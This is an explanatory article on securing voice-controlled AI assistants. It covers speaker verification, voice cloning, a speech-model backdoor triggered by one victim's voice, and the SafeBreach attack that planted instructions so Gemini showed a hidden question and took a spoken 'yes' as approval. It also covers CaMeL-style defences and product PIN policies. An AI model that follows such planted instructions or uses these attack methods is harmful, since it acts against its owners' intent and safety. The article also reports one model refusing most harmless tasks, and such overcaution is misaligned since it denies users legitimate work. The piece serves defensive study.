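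The simplest method uses a single microphone to check whether a voice came from a person or a loudspeaker. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey that loudspeakers and human vocal cords have different acoustic properties. For example, a small loudspeaker weakens the lowest frequencies of a voice and adds distortion. A better loudspeaker presumably alters the voice less.

Smart speakers can also compare the signals from their microphones. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, used the microphones' circular layout to keep the comparison reliable when the user moves or the surroundings change. They report an accuracy of 99.84% on 32,780 recordings with 14 spoofing devices, or about 52 mistakes. The method might also catch a laser command, which reaches only one microphone. But the check has to run inside the speaker, before software reduces the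 sound to a single channel. As with filters, a high score against known loudspeakers is weak evidence that the check would stop adaptive attacks.

Earphones and other wearables that touch the head can also check whether the sound they pick up matches the vibration of the wearer's skull, since speaking shakes the skull as well as the air. A stranger or a television cannot easily produce that vibration. This is probably the hardest liveness check to fool from across a room, but a smart speaker on a shelf cannot use it because it does not touch the user.

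Even a perfect liveness check would admit the visitor in the hall. It is also little use for files, because every podcast and voice message is a recording. For files, a device can only look for signs of synthesis in the signal. Detectors do this better for some cloning systems than for others, and an attacker can pick the one that the detector handles worst. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that had an equal error rate of 0.83% on the cloning systems it had learned from and 24.84% on eight others. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) gives results for nine systems that clone a voice with little or no training on it. The error was 5% or less for seven of them, about 9% for another and 22–24% for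 the last.

### Is the voice enrolled?

Speaker verification starts with a neural network that turns a stretch of speech into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Developers train the network so that two recordings of one person give similar embeddings, whatever the person says. During set-up, the device stores an embedding of the owner's voice, called a template. Later it compares new speech with the template, usually by cosine similarity:

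s = (e · t) / (|e| |t|)

Here e is the new embedding and t is the template. The score s is 1 if the two point in the same direction and near 0 if they are nearly perpendicular. The device accepts the speaker if s is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-accept rate (the share of strangers who pass) but raises the false-reject rate (the share of genuine attempts that fail).

In *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization*, Kim (2026) measured both rates for one verifier and how many cloned voices passed it.

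| Threshold | Genuine speakers rejected | Strangers accepted | Cloned voices accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.302 | 0% | 5% | 89.1% |
| 0.410 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 51.7% |
| 0.417 | 1.9% | 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.527 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 11.6% |

Someone who makes 20 requests a day would hardly ever have to repeat one at the loosest setting, and would repeat about one a day at the strictest. However, the loosest setting accepts one stranger in 20. A television drama can easily have 14 speaking parts, and if each voice had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one got through would be about 51%.

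The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, use a standard formula, which in plain notation is

cost = R · p · (false-reject rate) + A · (1 − p) · (false-accept rate)

where p is the share of attempts that come from the owner, R is the cost of rejecting the owner once and A is the cost of accepting a stranger once. Suppose p is 95%. With the rates in the table, 0.302 is the cheapest threshold as long as A is less than about five times R. Between five and about 80 times, 0.410 is cheapest, and above that 0.527 is. These boundaries are rough, because the 4.9% represents only five people out of 103. But a stranger who skips a song and a stranger who opens the front door clearly belong at opposite ends of the range, so a device that uses one threshold for both will be either annoying or unsafe.

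The genuine speakers in that test had made their recordings in a studio. Shangguan and colleagues tried 18 publicly available verifiers in 11 more varied conditions. The best, built on the speech model w2v-BERT 2.0, had an average equal error rate of 9.96%, whereas developers have reported 0.14% on the field's standard test for a verifier built on the same model. With half a second of speech, the average error across all 18 was 31% on one set of recordings and 36% on another. With three seconds, it fell to 5% and 16%. A wake word often lasts less than a second. However, a phone compares "Hey Siri" with the owner's earlier recordings of the same words, which is easier than matching unrelated snippets. Free-form follow-up requests don't have this advantage.

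Other voices in the background also make it harder to check who is speaking. When speakers overlapped heavily, the average error was 18% in one set of meeting recordings and 30% in a set of recordings made at home. An attacker who talks over the owner may therefore make the check less reliable.

### Copies, and sounds that only a verifier would accept

A strict threshold is much better at stopping strangers than clones, because a cloning system copies the features of the owner's voice that a verifier compares. Hong and colleagues set a verifier to accept just 0.01% of strangers. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The verifier accepted 43% of the clones from one system, 56% from another and 83% from the third.

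The paper goes too far in presenting this as a failure of commercial products. The team tested a well-known research design that they had trained themselves, and a phone or a bank may use something better. Clones also vary in quality, and only 11.6% of Kim's passed at the strictest setting. He made each one from a single recording of 3 to 16 seconds, using a workaround for a speech synthesiser whose developers had withheld the part that copies voices. Still, many people have posted 20 minutes of their own speech online, and a former partner may have hours of it.

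An attacker may not need a recording of the owner. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked verifiers that returned a score for how closely each attempt matched the owner's voice template, and used those scores to improve later attempts. They succeeded up to 91.65% of the time with 50 queries, where an earlier method had needed at least 10,000. Online verification services often return this score and smart speakers don't, so the attack is a greater danger to the online services. Hiding the score and limiting attempts would make the attack much harder, but Hwang and colleagues note that someone who controls the device running the check can read the score from its memory.

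The noise-like commands from 2019 posed a similar problem. When Abdullah and colleagues scrambled a recording of an enrolled person, speaker-identification models still attributed it to that person.

### A model that waits for its victim's voice

A tampered speech model that made the news in October 2026 changes one person's transcripts by adding an order to send $5,000. *You Are the Trigger*, the Imperial College London paper that presents the model, describes a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that a particular input sets off. Earlier audio backdoors usually required the attacker to get a special sound to the microphone, but this one responds to the victim's ordinary speech.

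The attacker needs access to the model during fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular use. The researchers first trained the model to tell speakers apart, then trained it on false transcripts of the victim's speech and correct transcripts of everyone else's. Two minutes of real recordings of the victim and 18 minutes of cloned speech were enough. After that, the attacker only has to wait for the victim to use a product that contains the model.

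In the first test, the model had to replace everything the target said with "I am hacked". When the target was the actor Judi Dench, Whisper-medium, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, did this on 90.2% of new recordings, and Nvidia's Parakeet did it on 97.0%. The false-positive rate on other people's voices was 1.7% for Whisper-medium and 0% for Parakeet. Results varied a lot by person, and Whisper-medium's success rate for four other actors was only 50–68%.

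The bank-transfer version of Whisper-medium added the transfer instruction to 93.2% of the target's transcripts. When it did, the four agents that received the transcripts made the transfer between 48% and 82% of the time, in a test environment with no real money. Multiplying these rates suggests that roughly 45–77% of the target's utterances would have led to a payment. A subtler version, which added or removed a "not", succeeded in 35% of the sentences where that was possible.

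This is a supply-chain attack, and a manufacturer can defend against it fairly well by training the model further on clean recordings. After the researchers did this to the tampered Whisper, the "I am hacked" backdoor worked no more than 2.3% of the time. The defence was less effective on Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-language model, where the backdoor still worked 46% of the time in one case. Speaker verification does not stop the attack, because the person talking is alive, enrolled and addressing the device, and the false instruction appears only after those checks have passed.

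### Does the owner intend this action?

AudioHijack also lets someone other than the verified speaker control what a device does, but it doesn't require a tampered model. Suppose a device's speaker verifier never makes a mistake, and the owner asks for a summary of a podcast that contains altered audio. The verifier correctly confirms that the owner made the request. The assistant then processes the podcast, and the altered audio makes the model email the owner's calendar to a stranger.

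Checking the voices in the podcast wouldn't help, because none of them belong to the owner, and an assistant that refused to process other people's speech could not summarise it. A developer could instead label the owner's words as a request and everything else as material to process. That might help against a spoken instruction if the model followed the labels, but an AudioHijack recording doesn't contain a spoken instruction.

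Verification works better when the owner plays a song without knowing it contains a hidden command, because the command is unlikely to match the owner's voice. But if the device checks the voice only on the wake word, which lasts less than a second, the owner may wake the device and the song may then give the command.

People can also say things they don't mean as requests. An owner might read a message aloud, repeat a phrase as a joke, or give a command because an abusive partner is forcing them to. The voice is really the owner's in each case, but no measurement of the sound can reliably establish intent. For anything serious, the device therefore has to ask, preferably through a separate confirmation.

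### Who gets turned away?

False rejections affect some groups of speakers more than others. Even the strongest verifiers that Shangguan and colleagues tested had equal error rates of 20–22% on recordings with varied accents and dialects. That figure doesn't show how often a device would wrongly reject people from a particular group, because an equal error rate is calculated with a threshold set for each test, whereas a product may use one threshold for everybody. For this reason, *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) does not treat equal error rates as a measure of fairness. A buyer would need to know how often the device wrongly rejects people from each group at the threshold the manufacturer chose.

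Kamel and colleagues also looked at emotion, using recordings of actors. The average error was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral and 25.6% when a neutral template was compared with fearful speech. Five of their 12 models had no special training in telling speakers apart, so a good verifier should do better in both cases. But a device would have a serious flaw if it was least likely to recognise its owner when they were frightened and calling for help.

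Illness can suddenly change a person's voice. Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification*, studied six people who had surgery for mostly advanced tongue tumours. The error rate was 1.00% when the researchers compared only recordings from before surgery, 6.35% when they included recordings from the month after surgery, and 3.50% when they instead included recordings from about six months after. In another six people, who had early-stage tumours, the error rate barely changed. Both groups were tiny, but across them, people with more severe speech problems tended to have higher error rates. Enrolling again after surgery would probably help, if the device lets users do so without first passing the voice check.

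Liveness detection may also reject people who cannot speak and use a communication aid, because the aid talks through a loudspeaker, which is what the check looks for. Children's voices change as they grow, so a voice template may stop matching within a few years. If a household never enrols its children, the device will treat them as strangers, which may be right for unlocking the front door but is unreasonable for switching on a bedroom light.

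The templates also need protection. Although a template is not a recording, a stolen one may be nearly as useful, because Hwang and colleagues trained a network to turn templates back into speech that a verifier accepts. The owner can't change their voice the way they could change a leaked password. Keeping the template on the device reduces the damage from a breach at the manufacturer, but it doesn't help visitors, whose voices the device has to analyse to decide that they aren't the owner.

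## What should a device do on the strength of sound alone?

Filters miss some hostile recordings, and a voice check can suggest who spoke but not what they want done. A careful designer therefore assumes that some hostile sound will get through and limits the damage it can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an AI agent has taken in untrusted material, that material should be unable to trigger a harmful action. This standard is especially demanding for a device with a microphone, because nearly all its input is unverified sound.

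Suppose a kitchen speaker runs an assistant with access to its owner's messages, files, shopping account and front door. In one evening it receives requests to play music, read out new messages, email a file, buy something and unlock the door. It cannot confirm that the owner made any of them.

### Sorting actions by the harm they can do

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a standard command for finding files, which can also run programs on the files it finds. They would instead give an agent a tool that only searches. Similarly, a kitchen assistant's email tool might send only to people in the owner's address book, and its shopping tool might have a weekly spending limit. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker controls everything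 the model writes. Someone has to choose the limits, though, and the assistant will fail when the owner wants something that person didn't foresee, such as emailing a new landlord.

Within those limits, a designer can grade actions by how much harm they could do and whether the owner could reverse them. The table shows one reasonable way to do this.

| Request | What a hostile request could do | Can the owner undo it? | What sound alone could do |
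|---|---|---|---|
| Play music | Annoy people | Yes | Play it |
| Read messages | Reveal a login code to anyone in earshot | No | Say how many there are |
| Email a file | Send private papers to a stranger | No | Prepare a draft |
| Buy something | Spend the owner's money | Usually, by cancelling or returning it | Put it in the basket |
| Unlock the door | Let in a burglar | No | Lock the door, but not unlock it |

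For the last three requests, the device can do the harmless part of the job on sound alone, and the owner has to do the rest another way. This is most inconvenient when voice control is most useful, such as when someone with both arms full of shopping wants to open the door without touching anything.

Grading actions one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action acceptable by itself can still complete a sequence the user has forbidden. For example, a device that plays music on request also lets an attacker play commands through its speaker. In 2022, researchers used a streamed radio station to make an Echo give itself commands. A speaker that lets any voice choose any station should therefore treat its own output as unverified sound too.

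### When is a confirmation worth the trouble?

A separate confirmation is approval by a route other than sound, such as a tap on an unlocked phone. Asking for one before every song would make the speaker useless. To work out when it is worth asking, let

- p be the share of requests of a given kind that are hostile
- L be the loss if the device carries out a hostile request
- c be the cost to the owner of confirming one request, in time and irritation.

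Without a confirmation, the average loss per request is pL. With one, the cost is c. Skipping it is therefore cheaper when pL < c, which means

p < c/L

If we value the inconvenience of confirming a request at 5 cents and the loss from a hostile request is $500, c/L is 0.05/500. The device should then skip the confirmation only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 such requests are hostile. The threshold is 1 in 100 for a $5 purchase and 1 in 1,000,000 for a $50,000 burglary.

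This assumes that a confirmation stops every hostile request. If it stops only a share s of them, asking prevents less harm, so the threshold for asking rises to c/(sL). For example, if owners approve half of the hostile requests without reading them, s is 0.5 and the $500 threshold rises to 1 in 5,000.

The hardest number to know is p. A manufacturer could estimate it from past requests, but an attacker chooses when to make the hostile ones. Suppose a device receives a million requests to email a file, and 20 are hostile. That rate, 1 in 50,000, is well below the threshold, so the manufacturer removes the confirmation. But suppose all 20 came while the device was playing an unfamiliar recording, and only 2,000 of the million requests came at those times. The rate is then 1 in 100. The attacks cost $10,000. Confirming just those 2,000 requests would have cost $100 and could have prevented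 the attacks, while confirming all million would have cost $50,000.

Taking the circumstances into account therefore helps, but an attacker can adapt again. If the device asks for confirmation only during unfamiliar recordings, the attacker has a reason to use ultrasound in a quiet room. Removing a confirmation can raise p by making attacks more profitable. One working recording could also spread to thousands of homes before the manufacturer notices any change in the average.

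Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, raised a similar objection to approving low-risk actions automatically. Attackers look for the cases that a statistical rule gets wrong. A fixed error rate works better for accidents, such as a television sounding like the owner, because nobody times them to do harm. For actions that could do serious harm, a manufacturer should consider what an attacker could do by choosing the moment, however rare attacks have been so far. Actions involving the door or the file would then always need confirmation.

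### A "yes" to a question nobody heard

A confirmation is useful only if people know what they are approving. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from the security company SafeBreach, describes how the company's researchers used a spoken "yes" to approve actions the user knew nothing about.

After the calendar attack that opened a window when the user said "thanks", Google blocked planted instructions that waited for such a word. By trial and error, the researchers concluded that a new check compared the user's reply with Gemini's previous output. If Gemini had asked "Do you want to open the window?", a "yes" made sense and the window opened. The new attack supplied that question without the user hearing it:

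1. The attacker sends a message containing planted instructions through an app such as WhatsApp or Slack.
2. The victim, who may be driving, asks Gemini to read out their notifications.
3. The instructions make Gemini display the question about the window as a link, which its speech software does not read out. Aloud, Gemini says that it had an error and asks whether the user is still there.
4. The victim says "yes". The check matches this reply to the question on the screen, and the window opens.

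In another version, Gemini asked aloud in Chinese about the window, then asked a harmless question in English. A victim who didn't know Chinese would probably mistake the first question for a glitch.

The same trick let the researchers save a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a task that read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. They could also make the phone join a Zoom meeting and stream video, even though Gemini was supposed to open only websites that Google considered safe. Gemini followed a redirect from one of those sites to the Zoom app without asking, so a list of permitted sites gives little protection unless the software also checks where they redirect.

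SafeBreach reported the attack in August 2025. In November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped it. The details became public in June 2026. Jungco (2026) reported in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* that the researchers had found no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the real world.

The planted instructions arrived as text, but the protection that failed was a spoken confirmation. Verifying the speaker's identity would not have helped, because the real owner said "yes". The confirmation failed because the compromised model wrote the question and the system accepted a reply that did not name the action. Similarly, Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation were weak because nothing outside the model enforced them.

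*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* suggests a better design, in which a request for approval restates what the user wanted, applies to one exact action, shows the combined consequences and makes claims the user can check. In the kitchen, software outside the model could send the phone the message "Unlock the front door now? Someone asked by voice at 18:42." A tap would approve only that unlocking. If Gemini had required such a tap for the window, the spoken "yes" would have had no effect.

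This would also have drawbacks. A driver cannot safely read the message, so the device would have to refuse the request until the car stopped. Owners who cannot see or tap a screen would need another physical control, or the safeguard against strangers would lock them out of their own devices.

### Why people stop reading

Even a clear question loses its value if the device asks too often. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, a problem he called dialog fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found evidence of this in 290 reports of trouble with AI agents that work on files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some people turn on to avoid hundreds of questions in a session. In 31, the question was uninformative, for example because it showed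 a command without explaining its effect on the files.

A household would face far fewer questions than someone using an agent for hours of work, so fatigue may be less severe. But the speaker's questions may arrive while people are cooking or looking after children. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when he was tired from jet lag.

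Asking for confirmation more often can sometimes be better, though. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested 48 people on tasks that an agent completed in several steps. Asking them to confirm at points along the way, instead of only at the end, shortened the tasks by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. This suggests that people will put up with questions that save them work, but the experiment concerned efficiency, so it does not show that they would catch an attack.

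### Keeping outside material away from the tools

Confirmation relies on a person to catch a hijacked model's mistake. Another approach is to keep hostile material away from the model that controls the tools. The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides an assistant into three parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes information between them.

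If the owner asks for a summary of the latest email, the process is as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a label, such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1, without receiving its contents.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, which writes a summary. The controller stores this as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the owner.

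An instruction in the email can spoil the summary, but it cannot reach the privileged model, which sends messages. Willison called his proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. It would also fail if a single programming mistake let the email's text reach the privileged model.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. If the owner asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. An instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model never reads the notes.

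Their 2025 system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking where each piece of information came from. The privileged model converts the user's request into a short program before anyone opens the notes. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. An address taken from the notes inherits their untrusted status. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks a rule, such as "send only to trusted recipients", and asks the user about any address the rule doesn't allow. Willison points out that someone has to write and maintain these rules, and that the questions can cause fatigue.

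In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on assistants in which a main agent delegates jobs to specialist agents, such as one for email and one for calendars. They made 949 attempts to hijack each model in each configuration. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL between agents too |
|---|---|---|---|
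| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the middle column all worked the same way. The main agent received outside material and correctly treated it as untrusted, but then copied it into a message to another agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and followed the planted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they prevented it by sending instructions and outside data between agents in separate fields.

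The protection made the assistants less capable. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Protecting the messages between agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average.

These tests also used CaMeL without its rules about where information may go, so they measure how well it stops an attacker from adding actions but not how well it protects Bob's document. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, found a similar trade-off, in which few attacks succeeded but CaMeL also completed fewer tasks. Speed matters too for voice assistants, because a person who has just spoken to a device expects a quick answer. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters or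 warnings, partly because the model has to write a program.

The dual-model pattern and programs like CaMeL's are two of the six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The other four are simpler.

| Design | Use in the kitchen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | "Play music" starts one of the owner's playlists | It cannot use what it finds in a later step |
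| The model commits to a list of actions before reading anything from outside | A hostile message cannot add "unlock the door" to "read my messages" | It cannot change its plan, and hostile material can still alter the contents of an email |
| A separate model without tools checks each item and gives a restricted answer | For each file, the model says only whether it is an invoice | It cannot pass on details, and a hostile file can still get itself selected |
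| The system deletes material from the model's input once it is no longer needed | The assistant turns a request into a search, then discards the request before writing the reply | The reply may miss details of what the owner wanted |

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quicker test. During one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
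- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as human approval. Otherwise, an attacker could use a spam email to make the agent collect the owner's private messages and send them to a stranger. Removing any one of the properties prevents this attack.

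The kitchen speaker has the first property whenever its microphone is on. Playing music adds only a harmless change. Emailing a file, buying something and unlocking a door each involve both a sensitive system and an outside effect, so they need approval. Reading messages aloud sends nothing over the internet, but it can still reveal private information to someone in the next room.

Starting a new session before a sensitive request would clear instructions left in the earlier conversation, but not a false memory like the one SafeBreach planted. Meta cautions that its rule does not prevent false answers and can fail when people approve warnings blindly.

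### When the request and the material are one sound

All these designs depend on the request being trustworthy. Willison warned that the dual-model pattern fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the request. With a microphone, other people's sound can enter the request without the owner doing anything.

The problem is manageable for files. An owner can type "summarise this podcast", and the software can store the podcast under a label and give it only to an audio-language model without tools. If the podcast were an AudioHijack recording, the model might still produce a false summary or a phishing link, but it could not send an email. In general, software should treat uploaded or played audio as data that can never authorise a tool call. This slows some useful requests. If the owner wants the dates from a relative's voice message in their calendar, the assistant can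 find the dates, but the owner has to approve the entries.

A microphone picks up the owner's voice along with every other sound in the room, so the software has no separate file to treat as untrusted. Suppose the owner says "play some music" and an actor on television adds "and unlock the door". A speech recogniser may put both in one transcript. CaMeL would then write a program that includes unlocking the door and run it as though the owner had asked for it. This is boundary laundering, because outside material has become part of the trusted request before CaMeL's tags can help.

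Two proposals would apply the tags earlier. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends tagging every piece of a transcript with its origin, such as an upload or a live stream, and keeping those tags as the text moves through the system. By default, the assistant would only describe what it heard. A serious action would need input by a second route, such as typing. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) would tag each input with a channel, a person and a device. Anything the assistant produced would inherit the tags of everything that contributed to it, and those tags would determine whether the assistant could take a serious action.

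The second design is specified precisely but comes with no measurements of a deployed system. It would also be difficult to use in an ordinary living room. Whenever the owner spoke with the television on, a strict system would tag the request as coming partly from the television and refuse to act on it alone. The tag for the person would also depend on speaker verification, which can be wrong.

Liu and colleagues tried to separate the voices instead. Their defence splits a recording into tracks and checks whether the instructions come from a consistent speaker, without needing a stored sample of the owner's voice. It reduced the average success rate of their ten attacks from 49% to 14%, though foreign-language instructions still succeeded 29% of the time and ultrasonic ones 34%. The system wrongly flagged no more than 1.5% of harmless requests in a station, a park, a bus or street traffic.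 It wrongly flagged 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking, although telling voices apart matters most in such settings.

Nobody seems to have combined all these pieces for sound. Wang, Kang and colleagues surveyed the field in October in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) and found that methods for separating trusted instructions from untrusted data mostly come from work on text. Controls on tools rarely take into account where a sound came from, whom the speaker was addressing or what the speaker is allowed to do.

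### Buttons, mute switches and undo

Pressing a button shows that someone is within reach of the device, which sound alone cannot show. With push-to-talk, the assistant receives sound only while someone holds the button. An owner who makes 20 ten-second requests a day would expose it to 200 seconds of sound, or about 0.2% of the day, and a hostile advert played at any other time would have no effect.

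Push-to-talk prevents hands-free use and does not stop someone who talks over the owner. It also fails if the assistant can turn on the microphone itself. SafeBreach points out that Gemini does this after asking a question, which let the attacker get several replies from the victim. A strict design would require the user to press the button again before each reply.

A hardware mute switch physically disconnects the microphone, so hijacked software cannot turn it back on. If the switch also cuts power to the microphone's circuits, ultrasound and laser attacks should fail because they need those circuits to be working. This is good protection overnight or during a private conversation, but people have to remember to use it, and a muted speaker cannot respond to its owner's voice.

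Other protections limit the damage after a hostile request has succeeded. Wang and colleagues recommend clear points at which the system can still stop an unsafe action, and ways to reverse it afterward. An email could wait in the outbox for a minute, and an order could wait an hour before payment. The device should also send an alert to the owner's phone so they find out in time to cancel. But an attacker might act at 3 a.m., when the owner is probably asleep, and some harms can't be reversed, such as a stranger hearing a login code.

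The owner also needs a reliable log. A hijacked model's account of its actions may be false, so the software that carries out those actions should write the log. It should include new memories and scheduled tasks, because the daily reading of messages in SafeBreach's attack would otherwise be easy to miss. Deleting a false memory should also remove its influence on later actions. On a shared device, however, a detailed log would let one member of the household monitor the others, which could be dangerous if that person is abusive.

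### Better models or outside limits?

Developers disagree about how much of this machinery they will need. Some hope to train models to recognise and ignore planted instructions. Others want limits that hold whatever the model does. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a response to Meta, the security commentator mbgsec welcomed such limits and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said prompt injection could be fixed.

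The results from Peters-Gill and colleagues support the case for better training. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Fable 5 resisted all but about 14. Adding CaMeL could prevent few further attacks, and it made both models noticeably worse at their work. A well-trained model can also handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, without interrupting the owner. Google responded to the notification attack with a better classifier, which stopped the reported attacks without removing the features those attacks used.

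But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect only the attacks in their benchmark. In tests, adaptive attackers have broken every leading model they targeted. Fable 5's score may also be misleadingly high, because the model refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks even without an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They note that altered images still fool vision models after more than a decade of research.

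Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in security, because attackers will search for the other 1%. That standard is too strict for a request to play music, where an occasional failure does little harm, but it is right for unlocking a front door. SafeBreach similarly objects to relying on a single "magic box" that receives instructions from both the system and the user. Some model developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without settling what the agent is allowed to do there.

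Limits outside the model can also fail, because a rule may be badly written or a tired owner may approve a request without reading it. But a manufacturer can inspect and test a rule that sound alone never unlocks the door, whereas no test can show how a model will respond to every recording someone might make. Better models still help because they make fewer suspicious requests, so the owner is more likely to read the rest. Meta presents its rule as necessary only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Developers have published too little evidence to justify relaxing that rule for sound.

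## What do products and laws require today?

Amazon, Google and Apple already restrict some of what voice commands can do, but their limits differ. The table lists the main limits, as the companies and some lock makers describe them. A "recognised" voice is one that the product has matched, correctly or not, to an enrolled person.

| Product | Any voice | A recognised voice | A PIN or an unlocked phone |
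|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa speaker | General requests; purchases, unless the owner restricts them | Personal content; purchases, if the owner chooses that limit | Unlocking a door; purchases, if the owner sets a code |
| Google home speaker | Music, lights, timers, general questions | Email, calendar, private playlists | Unlocking a door, opening a garage, disarming an alarm |
| Gemini on a locked Android phone | Nothing hands-free, because "Hey Google" needs an enrolled voice | Lights, alarms, directions; calls and texts, if the owner allows them | Reading the calendar; unlocking a door, in a separate app |
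| Apple HomePod | Music, timers, weather | Messages, calls, calendar, "secure accessories" | Some requests, which the owner authenticates on an iPhone |

### Purchases

Amazon leaves most of the protection for voice shopping to the owner. Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* explains how to disable voice orders. Owners who keep them on can limit orders to recognised voices or, according to Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*, set a four-digit code.

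According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, the limit on voices does not cover Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video, Alexa skills or Amazon Pay, so an unrecognised voice can presumably still order them. These are mostly small purchases, and children sometimes make them. A writer for Tom's Guide, for example, reported that their kids had bought an Alexa add-on.

Google let people confirm purchases through its older Assistant with Voice Match, its speaker-verification feature. According to ITPro's *Google Assistant can now verify payments using your voice*, Google capped the size of each transaction and the number per day, but would not give the figures. These caps limit the loss if the voice check accepts an impostor.

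### Door locks

Google's *Secondary User Verification* states that products will be certified only if the assistant asks for a PIN before it unlocks a door, opens a garage or window, disarms an alarm, or switches a security camera on or off. For less sensitive devices, the manufacturer can have the assistant ask "Are you sure?" and accept a spoken "yes". Google doesn't recommend this for security devices, and an attacker's recording could include the "yes".

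Alexa also asks for a PIN before unlocking a door by voice. When the feature launched, Consumer Reports wrote that it was off by default, and that owners needed their Amazon password to turn it on and had to say the PIN every time. eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R20 with Alexa or Google Voice* describes a similar process for one of its locks.

A spoken PIN helps against broadcasts, because whoever makes a hostile advert doesn't know the PIN in each home. A stranger with three guesses at a random four-digit PIN has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of getting it right. But the device hears the PIN through the same microphone as the command, so the PIN isn't a separate confirmation. A visitor who hears it once can use it later, and a recording of the owner unlocking the door contains both the right voice and the right PIN. Schlage, another lock maker, recommends changing the PIN regularly.

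Schlage also lets owners include unlocking in Alexa routines, which are saved sets of actions. If a spoken phrase can start such a routine without a PIN, the phrase effectively serves as the PIN, and the owner may not think to keep it secret.

Gemini on a phone is stricter. Google says it can't unlock a door or complete any security action that needs a PIN. Instead, it opens the Google Home app, where the owner unlocks the door by hand. This is close to requiring a tap on an unlocked phone, as a careful designer would. Nuki, a lock manufacturer, tells customers that Google Home speakers also no longer lock or unlock its locks by voice, because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation involving the PIN. In this case, the move to a language model removed a risky ability, though apparently as a side effect.

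### Messages and personal data

On Google's speakers, access to email, calendar entries and photos depends on a setting called personal results. With Voice Match on, someone whose voice the speaker doesn't recognise can't access any of them. Turning Voice Match off also turns personal results off, but the owner can switch them back on. Google warns in *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays* that anyone can then access them. A smart display may also show upcoming appointments to anyone nearby, unless the owner hides them.

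Other data are open to more people. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* says that guests who ask for a YouTube video get it from the account of the first person who enrolled. Subscribers to Google's most expensive home plan can also ask what their security cameras recorded, and the answer to a question like "What happened in my home today?" would be useful to a burglar. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that whoever manages the household can restrict these searches to matched voices or open them to guests and children.

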